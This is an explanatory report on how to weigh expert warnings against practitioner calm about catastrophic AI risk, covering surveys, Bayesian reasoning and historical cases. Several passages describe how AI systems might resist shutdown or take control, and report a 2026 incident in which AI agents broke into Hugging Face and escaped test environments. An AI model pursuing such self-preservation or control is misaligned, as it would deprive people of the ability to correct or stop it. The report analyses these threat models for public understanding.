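# How to weigh expert concern about catastrophic AI risk against practitioner familiarity

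## The claim, the people who judge it and the terms they use

Some of the best-known scientists in artificial intelligence (AI) now warn that advanced AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. Others of equal standing consider this science fiction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried.

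People who cannot settle the technical question themselves will soon hear two short arguments. The first is that the danger is serious because leading experts are alarmed, and the second, the argument from familiarity, is that it is not serious because people who work with these systems are not alarmed. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, gave a blunt version of the second argument to the French newspaper *Libération*. According to *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he said in the interview that many of the worried young staff at AI companies "aren't really engineers", and that Hinton has never created a company offering real services to real people.

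Both arguments rely on people's opinions instead of a reason to think that AI will or won't kill anyone. There is nothing wrong with relying on testimony, which is how people learn most of what they know about medicine or distant countries. But the listener has to know exactly what the witness is claiming, and how likely the witness would be to claim it if it were false.

### Several claims under one name

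"AI risk" covers outcomes of very different severity. In an accident in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Far worse accidents are possible. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues reject the extinction warnings but grant that a flawed and not very clever system inside a nuclear weapons programme could contribute to millions of deaths.

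In this report, a global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An event can be one without being the other. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity and then ended would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If AI systems permanently took over every important decision without killing anyone, the catastrophe would be existential but not global.

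A person can hold a different opinion about each of these outcomes without contradiction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), Bengio divides the catastrophic risks into three kinds: weak actors causing chaos, strong actors concentrating power, and humans losing control to rogue AI. Only the last needs an AI that escapes its makers.

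The period a forecast covers matters as much. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Hinton puts the risk that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20% over "the coming decades" (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). A safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic puts it at more than 10% over the next ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Someone who expected the danger to begin in the 2030s could accept all three numbers. A forecast "by 2100" covers yet another period, and a forecast of the same event with no end date can only be equal or higher.

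Then there is the question of whether a probability is conditional on very capable AI arriving at all. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, the relation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe, given very capable AI)

Suppose one person thinks very capable AI is 90% likely this century and catastrophe 5% likely if it arrives. Another thinks its arrival is 10% likely and catastrophe 45% likely if it arrives. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 4.5%, but they disagree widely on the two estimates behind that figure. News of rapid progress in AI should greatly alarm the second person but hardly change the view of the first, who already expected it.

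### The case for danger and the case against

The case for danger starts from an ordinary engineering fault, in which developers describe a goal slightly wrong and the system achieves what they described. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the example of an agent trained to collect points in a racing game, which learned to drive in circles collecting points without ever finishing. This fault is a nuisance in a weak system but could be much worse in a very capable one, because of what the field calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing interference, help with almost any final goal, so systems with quite different goals would tend to take the same steps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a well-known illustration, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips.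 It takes resources from everything else and resists anyone who tries to stop it, since stopping means fewer paper clips. Hinton uses the example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide. An AI of moderate intelligence might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A more intelligent one would see that nobody meant that. It might still take control, Hinton adds in an interview described in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), "because that's the way to get stuff done". The end point is loss of control, where people can no longer correct the system or switch it off.

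The opposing view is that AI is a tool people can control. Huang holds a pure form of this view. According to 董's summary of his September 2026 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he sees AI as software with an objective and no will, and keeping it safe as an engineering problem. Richards and colleagues add that AI runs on power stations, chip factories, mines and cables that people build and maintain, so a superintelligence, meaning a system better than humans at almost any cognitive task, would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy. Robotics lags far behind software, and each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene. They also argue that none of the ways one species has driven another extinct (competition for resources, hunting,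 changes to the environment) applies to current AI. A further argument is that if progress is gradual, developers can find and fix errors while they are still small.

The objection that AI has no will doesn't answer the paper clip argument, which assumes only a machine with an objective and a great deal of competence. The Brookings essay itself calls AI a tool in one paragraph and the problem of misspecified goals real in the next. AI's dependence on human labour is a much stronger objection, but it bears mainly on extinction. A system that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive but no particular reason to leave them in charge. Richards and colleagues do consider an AI that manipulates people into building things for it, but they propose the sort of training and software that people use against phishing, which seems a thin defence against a superintelligence.

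One version of the argument from time has held up worst. In July 2025 the Brookings essay found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies. The version based on mines and power stations still stands. The remaining question is whether people would notice a dangerous system early enough and still be able to stop it. This is probably the main crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's view of the whole dispute.

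### Who holds these views, and what they say now

The most famous testimony to the danger is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) notes that leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, did not sign.

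The sentence ranks a priority and gives no probability, date or mechanism, so it doesn't support the release's headline, which places the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed it, told Fortune (2026) in August that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more would be guessing. Someone could therefore sign it while believing the chance is Hinton's 20% or one in a million. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely" but "not an impossibility". Ibrahim and these critics might give the same number if they had to name one, but they certainly disagree about whether the risk should be a global priority.

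Hinton has kept his estimate at 10% to 20%, though in October 2026 he responded to criticism from Huang by saying he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. That month, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter. Constantin's account of the letter shows how easily different claims can be confused. The signatories want an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, but someone could sign the letter solely out of worry about computer break-ins.

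Bengio's statements seem to vary in optimism, most likely because he thinks a fix may exist but doubts that companies and governments will adopt it in time. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution. In September he warned of lost control in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), though he described the destruction of humanity as "an extreme" and added that the shutdown of a banking system would also be very serious. In November CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

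LeCun has not changed his view either. He told Forlini in October 2026 that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did what people had asked of them inside badly designed test environments. In Seoul that month, he argued that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that no all-powerful system will appear suddenly, because progress comes gradually and in many fields, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president and co-author of the essay with Richards, argued in *The Next Leap for Intelligence* (2026), a podcast episode from March, that true general intelligence is already here, and he was optimistic about where it leads. Someone can hold that view about capability and still think extinction very unlikely.

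### The groups of speakers

"Expert" is too loose a word for all these people. A practitioner builds, trains or applies AI systems at work without specialising in their long-term risks. A safety researcher studies those risks or tries to reduce them. A company insider works at one of the companies that develop the most capable models. These groups overlap. The Anthropic researcher with the ten-year forecast is both a safety researcher and an insider, and Bengio, who helped to invent the methods, now also runs LawZero, a non-profit for building safer AI. In forecasting studies, domain experts are participants whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

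Given these terms, the argument from familiarity has to be narrowed. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) describes a warning from a researcher who had worked at one of the leading companies, days after Jacob Coxon of Anthropic gave a similar one. Both know the systems, so the argument can apply at most to practitioners in the narrower sense. Surveys are needed to establish how many of those practitioners are in fact calm.

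### How much a witness should move a listener

There is a standard way to measure this. The Bayes factor of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, turn the starting probability into odds (the chance for, divided by the chance against) and multiply:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

A reader might give a 2% chance (odds of 2 to 98) to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. She then learns that a leading AI scientist is publicly alarmed. She guesses that the scientist would be 60% likely to raise the alarm if the catastrophe were coming and 20% likely if it were not. The Bayes factor is 3, so the odds become 6 to 98 and her probability rises to 5.8%. Then she hears that a practitioner she respects is calm. She thinks this calm is 50% likely if the claim is true and 80% likely if it is false, a factor of 0.625,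 which lowers her probability to 3.7%. The figures are invented, but they show what is wrong with both of the short arguments. The scientist's alarm tripled the odds but left the claim improbable, and the practitioner's calm then cut the odds by about a third, which is far from refuting the claim. If an expert would say the same thing whether or not the claim were true, the factor is 1 and her probability should stay the same, however eminent the expert is.

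Multiplying like this is valid only when the witnesses are independent. If our reader counted ten alarmed scientists as ten separate factors of 3, she would go from 2% to over 99.9%, which is absurd if nine of them got their view from the tenth. She should also watch for selection effects, which are distortions caused by who enters a group or answers a survey. People who fear AI are more likely to go into safety research, so the fear among safety researchers partly reflects who joins the field. Practitioners select themselves too, since someone who came to think the work dangerous might well leave it. The charge that the concern spreads like belief in a cult is a similar claim, because it implies that people would be alarmed whether or not they had grounds. The part of the charge that can be tested is whether they belong to a high-control group, one that restricts its members' information,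 contacts and exit.

All of this can show what is reasonable to believe now, but not whether the catastrophe will happen. A belief is reasonable if it fits the evidence a person has, and reasonable beliefs often turn out to be false. Hinton's comparison is that you wouldn't board a bus if you were told there was a 10% chance it would crash. The bus would arrive safely nine times in ten, but staying off it would still be sensible. Similarly, an uneventful 2100 would not show that people who worried in 2026 were foolish. People can also be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. Bengio told 80000_Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly was unacceptable to him.

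But the bus comparison makes the case look stronger than it is, in two ways. Someone who misses a bus loses little, whereas Hinton himself expects immense benefits from AI. And a figure for buses could come from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a chosen class of past cases. Judging from how often similar things have happened is called taking the outside view, and reasoning through the particulars of the case is called taking the inside view. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences, so Hinton's percentage leans heavily on the inside view, which gives some force to Huang's complaint that it is "not grounded on science" (though an exact zero by 2030 has no such record behind it either). High stakes can't make up for the missing record. Richards and colleagues compare the attempt to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because damnation would be infinitely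 bad. By the same reasoning, if extinction is infinitely bad, any probability of it above zero outweighs every other problem.

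## Decide what each group is qualified to judge

Nobody has a record of past superintelligences, so people tend to judge from the AI they know. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* includes two answers that illustrate this argument from familiarity. One respondent wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." Another complained that people see AI as evil when they ought to know roughly how it works, as they should with a washing machine. Only about 3% of respondents named existential risk, but that figure doesn't measure how probable they think it is, since someone can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 5% chance.

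### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. I see every day how these systems work and how they fail.
2. Future systems will be similar.
3. So the fear of an existential catastrophe is misplaced.

Practitioners' claim to see how the systems work is partly true. They know a lot about how current systems behave in ordinary use, but much less about why. They know, for example, how often a model gives a confident wrong answer and how much human effort keeps an impressive demonstration running. But someone who builds a customer service tool on another company's model may never have trained a model, and even the people who train them can't simply read a model's goals from its billions of numerical settings. In nearly 4% of the answers in London, this opacity was the main worry. One respondent wrote that "we still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens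 inside an AI".

The claim that future systems will be similar is a forecast, and daily work with current systems doesn't establish it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a survey in which one AI expert objected that people who predict rapid progress "extrapolate naively" from graphs. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) That may be fair, but anyone who expects future AI to resemble today's is extrapolating too. Forecasts of little change have done badly, and the Brookings essay's verdict on AI research agents is one example.

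*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes the 1941 version of an old experiment on when experience carries over to a new situation. Boys in Cincinnati fired a BB gun at an underwater target, which wasn't where it appeared to be because light bends at the surface. The experimenters explained refraction to one group and told the other only to try to hit the target. Both groups practised at one depth. When the experimenters changed the depth, the boys who knew about refraction needed fewer shots to adjust, so practice helped more when the boys also understood why their shots missed. Practitioners have had plenty of practice with current AI models, but nobody yet has an equivalent of the law of refraction for how a model's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable.

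Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Badly specified goals should cause only nuisances in today's systems whether or not the case for danger is right. Years of uneventful work with current AI are therefore about equally likely either way, which makes them weak evidence, with a Bayes factor close to 1. A practitioner can make a better argument by naming the feature that keeps current systems harmless and explaining why future systems will keep it. The argument about power stations and mines has this form. But listeners can then examine that feature themselves, so the practitioner's years of experience matter much less.

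### How a non-expert can tell who is an expert

A novice who hears two experts disagree can assess the question herself or assess the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* notes that assessing the question herself is unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage over her. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) therefore identifies five sources of evidence that a novice could use to compare the experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

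Credentials don't help here, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share the same prize. Arguments help a little, because even if a novice can't check an expert's premises, she can notice whether he answers the other side's points. Richards and colleagues consider how an AI might manipulate people, so they do better on this test than Huang, who leaves the paper clip argument unanswered. But Goldman warns that a quick, smooth answer may only reflect skill in debating.

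His treatment of agreement is more exact. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. Their joint testimony has this Bayes factor:

[P(X believes H, given H) ÷ P(X believes H, given not-H)] × [P(Y believes H, given H and X's belief) ÷ P(Y believes H, given not-H and X's belief)]

The second bracket is the evidence Y adds to X's. If Y would follow X 80% of the time whether or not H were true, the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing, even though Y sometimes disagrees with X. If Y checks X's reasons, and would agree 80% of the time when H is true but only 40% when it is false, Y's agreement doubles the odds of H. The same reasoning applies both to calm that engineers pick up from colleagues and to alarm that spreads from one charismatic writer.

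Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because claims that only an expert can assess today sometimes become easy for anyone to check. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, which anyone there could check on that day. An astronomer with many such successes deserves trust about the next eclipse. But nobody would be left to confirm a prediction of human extinction, so neither practitioners nor safety researchers have a track record on the catastrophe itself.

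Psychologists who specialise in experts' mistakes and those who specialise in their successes agree on what a trustworthy hunch requires. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced nurse who feels that a baby is seriously ill meets both conditions, but a trader with a hunch about a share price doesn't, and neither do experts who make long-range political forecasts.

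Practitioners are qualified to judge many questions because they get regular feedback. They find out within minutes whether a model can do a task, and over the years they develop a good sense of what will break. Safety researchers also get quick feedback on whether a model cheats or disobeys in an experiment. Neither group has had any feedback on existential catastrophe. Each group also sees a skewed sample of model behaviour. Safety researchers build tests to bring out bad behaviour, while practitioners mostly work with products that companies have trained to behave well.

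We also can't rely on the experts to notice where their skill runs out. Auditors, for instance, are good with hard figures such as money owed to a company but much worse at spotting fraud, and an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a question is one he can judge well. Hinton's certainty that the danger is serious and LeCun's certainty that it isn't should therefore both count for little.

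### Experts outside their field

Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespasser" for someone who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Expertise in a field requires enough of its evidence and the skill to interpret it. Many questions need the evidence or skills of several fields, as the question of what killed the dinosaurs needs palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Someone who knows only one of the relevant fields has reason to be less confident, unless he has a good defence for trespassing on the others.

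Whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe is a question of this kind. It helps to break the claim into four links, each assuming the ones before it.

| Link | Question | Who has relevant experience |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will AI become able to overpower human institutions? | People who train the leading models; practitioners, on what current models can't do |
| Goals | Would such an AI pursue ends that nobody intended? | Researchers who train models; safety researchers who test them |
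| Control | Could people notice, correct it or switch it off? | Safety researchers; computer security specialists; operators of power grids and similar systems |
| Society's response | Would companies and governments act in time? | Regulators, accident investigators, historians, political scientists |

Nobody is an expert on the whole chain. Safety researchers who announce a probability of catastrophe are going beyond their expertise, into politics and economics at least. Practitioners who dismiss the danger are also going beyond theirs, but they have one advantage. The chain fails if any link fails, so strong evidence against one link can justify calm, while alarm needs support for all four. A reader who gives each link a 40% chance should put the whole chain at about 2.6%. If a practitioner convinces her that sufficient capability has only a 1% chance, the total falls to about 0.06%. If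 a safety researcher instead convinces her that control would certainly fail, the total rises only to 6.4%.

Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, and doubts that any of them often works. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. A practitioner could say this of safety research, much as Ballantyne himself dismisses astrology while admitting that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks. But it is hard to know that a field is worthless, and a dismissal means little from someone who hasn't studied the work. The second defence is that one's own evidence settles the matter. This is the practitioner's best hope, because of the weak-link advantage, and it applies most naturally to claims about capability. But capability is also where the evidence has moved most against the sceptics since 2025. The third defence is that one's skills transfer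 to the new field. Some surely do, but a practitioner's experience of control comes mostly from switching off programs that don't resist. A security specialist with years of experience against human attackers is probably a better guide.

Levy and Varley are more forgiving in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a trespasser must also have a good sense of when and to whom to defer. This seems right, and the listener can check for that sense. She can ask an engineer which researchers' work on control he has read, and ask a safety researcher which economists or historians changed her mind about how governments respond to danger.

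### What Field's survey found

Field surveyed AI experts to measure how well they know the ideas behind concern about catastrophic AI risk, and whether that knowledge correlates with being concerned. He defined an expert as someone with graduate-level training in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were PhD students. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about 16% worked in industry. Only ten were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, ERA in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

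Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The four from machine learning were machine learning algorithms, logistic regression, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields. The four from AI safety were:

- the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably)
- scalable oversight (keeping control of systems that become more capable than people)
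- instrumental convergence
- coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed)

A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. In the results, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but the paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.

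Nearly two-thirds of these experts seemed barely familiar with instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for the danger, but some of them may know the idea and not the name. If they don't know the idea either, their lack of concern can't be a judgment of the argument. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means. Unfamiliarity with a term was also common for empirical risk minimisation, the practice of choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. 43% were just as unfamiliar with that term, yet people who train models do this all the time, so some of them evidently know the practice and not the name.

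Respondents also rated nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Their answers formed two loose clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected self-preservation drives and thought researchers should be concerned. The table gives average agreement with five of the statements on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

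| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

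AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so they seem to come from seven people, and the other columns are more informative. On average, people in industry thought the risks were overstated, but they also thought that researchers should be concerned and leaned against the idea that an off switch will always work. Across the sample, 43% called the risks overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent. The doubt about existing methods may well have faded, since Field collected these answers before the progress of 2025 and 2026.

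Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. In his data, people who knew scalable oversight or instrumental convergence well were less likely to hold the tool beliefs, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Familiarity therefore accounts for only about 4% to 9% of the variation in answers, though he calls the link strong. For the alignment problem, the best known of the safety concepts, the correlations were 0.12 or less. Familiarity with any of the three concepts had almost no relation to agreeing that researchers should be concerned. The sample also included safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and reject the tool beliefs. Even ten such people in a sample of 111 could produce much of a correlation that small.

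Whatever link remains may exist because learning the arguments makes people concerned, or because people who are already concerned learn the vocabulary. The second certainly happens. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience at a talk on the subject gave an average risk of 50.5% before the talk began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. Differences in wording and date explain part of the gap, but much of it probably reflects who chooses to attend such a talk. Researchers who had thought little about the subject also gave the same median risk as researchers overall, which counts against the idea that ignorance explains a lack of concern.

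An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations, and Field included a small one. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect. Field suspects that people hold settled worldviews and resist changing them. Another possible explanation is that only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text, and the readings took less than five minutes. An experiment this small could have detected only a large effect, so either of the original two explanations could still be right.

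Even if learning the arguments does raise concern, that wouldn't show the concern to be correct. People who know the vocabulary of astrology probably believe in it more than most, because believers wrote the books. In the survey, the safety researchers also knew the machine-learning concepts slightly less well than the other groups, especially harder ones such as Markov random fields. There were only ten of them, mostly from one fellowship, so the result can't show that safety researchers in general are weaker on the technology. Still, a listener may reasonably ask worried speakers about their technical experience, and ask unworried ones what they have read.

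### What familiarity does to the sense of danger

Familiarity changes how dangerous something feels, even when the danger stays the same. Psychologists asked experts and members of the public to rate thirty activities and technologies on qualities such as how familiar, controllable and dreaded their risks were. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, and people saw its risks as unfamiliar, uncontrollable, delayed and potentially catastrophic. An AI takeover would surely get similar ratings, so outsiders would fear it even if the danger were small. People who work with a technology every day stop finding it strange, so they would tend to be calm even if the danger were large. Both effects make a gut feeling weaker evidence about the danger, pushing its Bayes factor towards 1.

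The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how this can happen to professionals. Hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber seals should have closed, and all seven crew members died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the official inquiry, the physicist Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

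Seals had come back eroded from earlier flights. One had eroded to a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers hadn't meant the seals to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Each safe return had made the erosion look more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this pattern the normalisation of deviance.

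The safe returns were very weak evidence for the managers' figure. All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had come back. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% if the true chance of loss was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. By the end of the programme NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68, so the engineers had been much closer.

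Working closely with a technology doesn't always make someone the best judge of its risks, though Challenger is sometimes taken to show that it does. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's main engines put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. All of them knew the engines, and the makers were the most confident, perhaps because of who employed them. What people had been looking at also mattered, since the managers were familiar with completed flights and the engineers with damaged parts. A practitioner who is calm because his AI products work well is in something like the managers' position. One who has investigated why AI agents broke out of a test environment, and is still calm, deserves much more attention.

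### Two more cases

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London, and soon afterwards he thought of a way to get that power. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, the reaction would keep growing on its own. Physicists discovered the fission of uranium in late 1938, and the first controlled chain reaction ran in Chicago in December 1942.

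Rutherford had the best practical knowledge of the nucleus in the world, and he was right about the experiments he knew, which used far more energy than they released. But he wrongly assumed that future methods would be similar. Szilard had much less experience, but he had thought of a specific mechanism, the neutron chain reaction, that Rutherford's experience didn't rule out. He didn't yet know which element would sustain it.

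The alarm over recombinant DNA ended differently. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another, because the altered bacteria might spread disease or cancer. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on strict precautions. The most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people in the public debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Over the next few years, laboratory tests and advice from infectious-disease specialists convinced most biologists that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria could not start an epidemic. The US authorities relaxed the rules, and the feared disaster did not happen.

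The worried biologists were practitioners who knew their technique better than anyone and had no commercial reason to frighten the public. But whether an altered bacterium could survive in the gut and spread from person to person was a question for another field, and people in that field were less worried. The precautions were still sensible in 1975, before anyone had the evidence, and the biologists dropped many of them once they had it.

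People remember Rutherford because he was wrong and forget the many eminent scientists who were right to call something impossible, so the three cases should not be counted as two to one in favour of alarm. They are more useful for the questions they suggest. A listener can ask a calm expert whether his experience covers the mechanism that the worried side describes, as Rutherford's did not. She can ask a worried expert whether specialists in the other relevant fields share the worry, and what test would make him drop it. The biologists could answer the second question with tests on bacteria and mice. For AI, researchers can run comparable tests on a model's goals and on some methods of control, but not on how the world would respond to a system that had already escaped control.

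## Read the surveys of expert opinion

In January 2024 journalists reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Late in 2025 Karanam asked in a headline whether AI researchers were concerned about the existential threat, and answered, "Our survey suggests not". Both reports drew on the opinions of thousands of researchers, and the two sets of results are compatible. Five questions help a reader to see why, and to avoid most of the mistakes people make with such surveys:

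1. Who did the organisers ask?
2. How many of those people answered, and why might the others have stayed away?
3. What event did the question describe, by what date and on what assumptions?
4. How might the wording or the answer format have steered people?
5. Is the published figure a median, a mean or a share of respondents?

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The 5% comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. In October 2023 they reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for a completed survey, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Most respondents count as practitioners, but the sample leaves out the many engineers who apply AI models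 at work and never publish.

Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This outcome is very close to what "existential catastrophe" means.

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
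| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer was 5% both among respondents in industry and among those in academia. Among respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia, it was 10%.

People asked about losing control of AI gave higher probabilities, on average, than people asked about AI advances in general. This is a logical mistake, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause the catastrophe. Grace and colleagues assigned the two versions of the question at random, so the groups should have held much the same views. The means differed by 3.2 points, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The phrase about control probably brought a vivid story to mind, and vivid stories feel more likely than vague ones.

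The answers about timing were much more inconsistent. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues report this openly and take it as a sign that the forecasts aren't a reliable guide.

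Someone who quotes 5% and someone who quotes 16% may also be describing the same answers, one using the median and the other the mean. Suppose five researchers give 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median, the answer in the middle, is 5%, and the mean is 17.6%. The real answers are similarly lopsided, with many low numbers and a few very high ones. The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is the right figure for a reader who wants to give every researcher's estimate equal weight because she can't tell whose is best, but a few careless high answers can raise it a lot.

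### The people who didn't answer

Nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond think, but we can still calculate a minimum. At least half of the 15% who responded gave a probability of 5% or more, so at least 7.5% of all the researchers contacted held this view. If everyone who didn't respond agreed with them, the share would be at least 92.5%.

Another question, which nearly everyone answered, raises the minimum slightly. Grace and colleagues asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, and 57.8% of respondents, about 1,560 people or 8.5% of those contacted, gave it at least 5%.

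Some people who work on AI take the danger seriously, but 8.5% is far from a majority. Concluding from that figure that "the typical AI researcher says 5%" requires assuming that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did.

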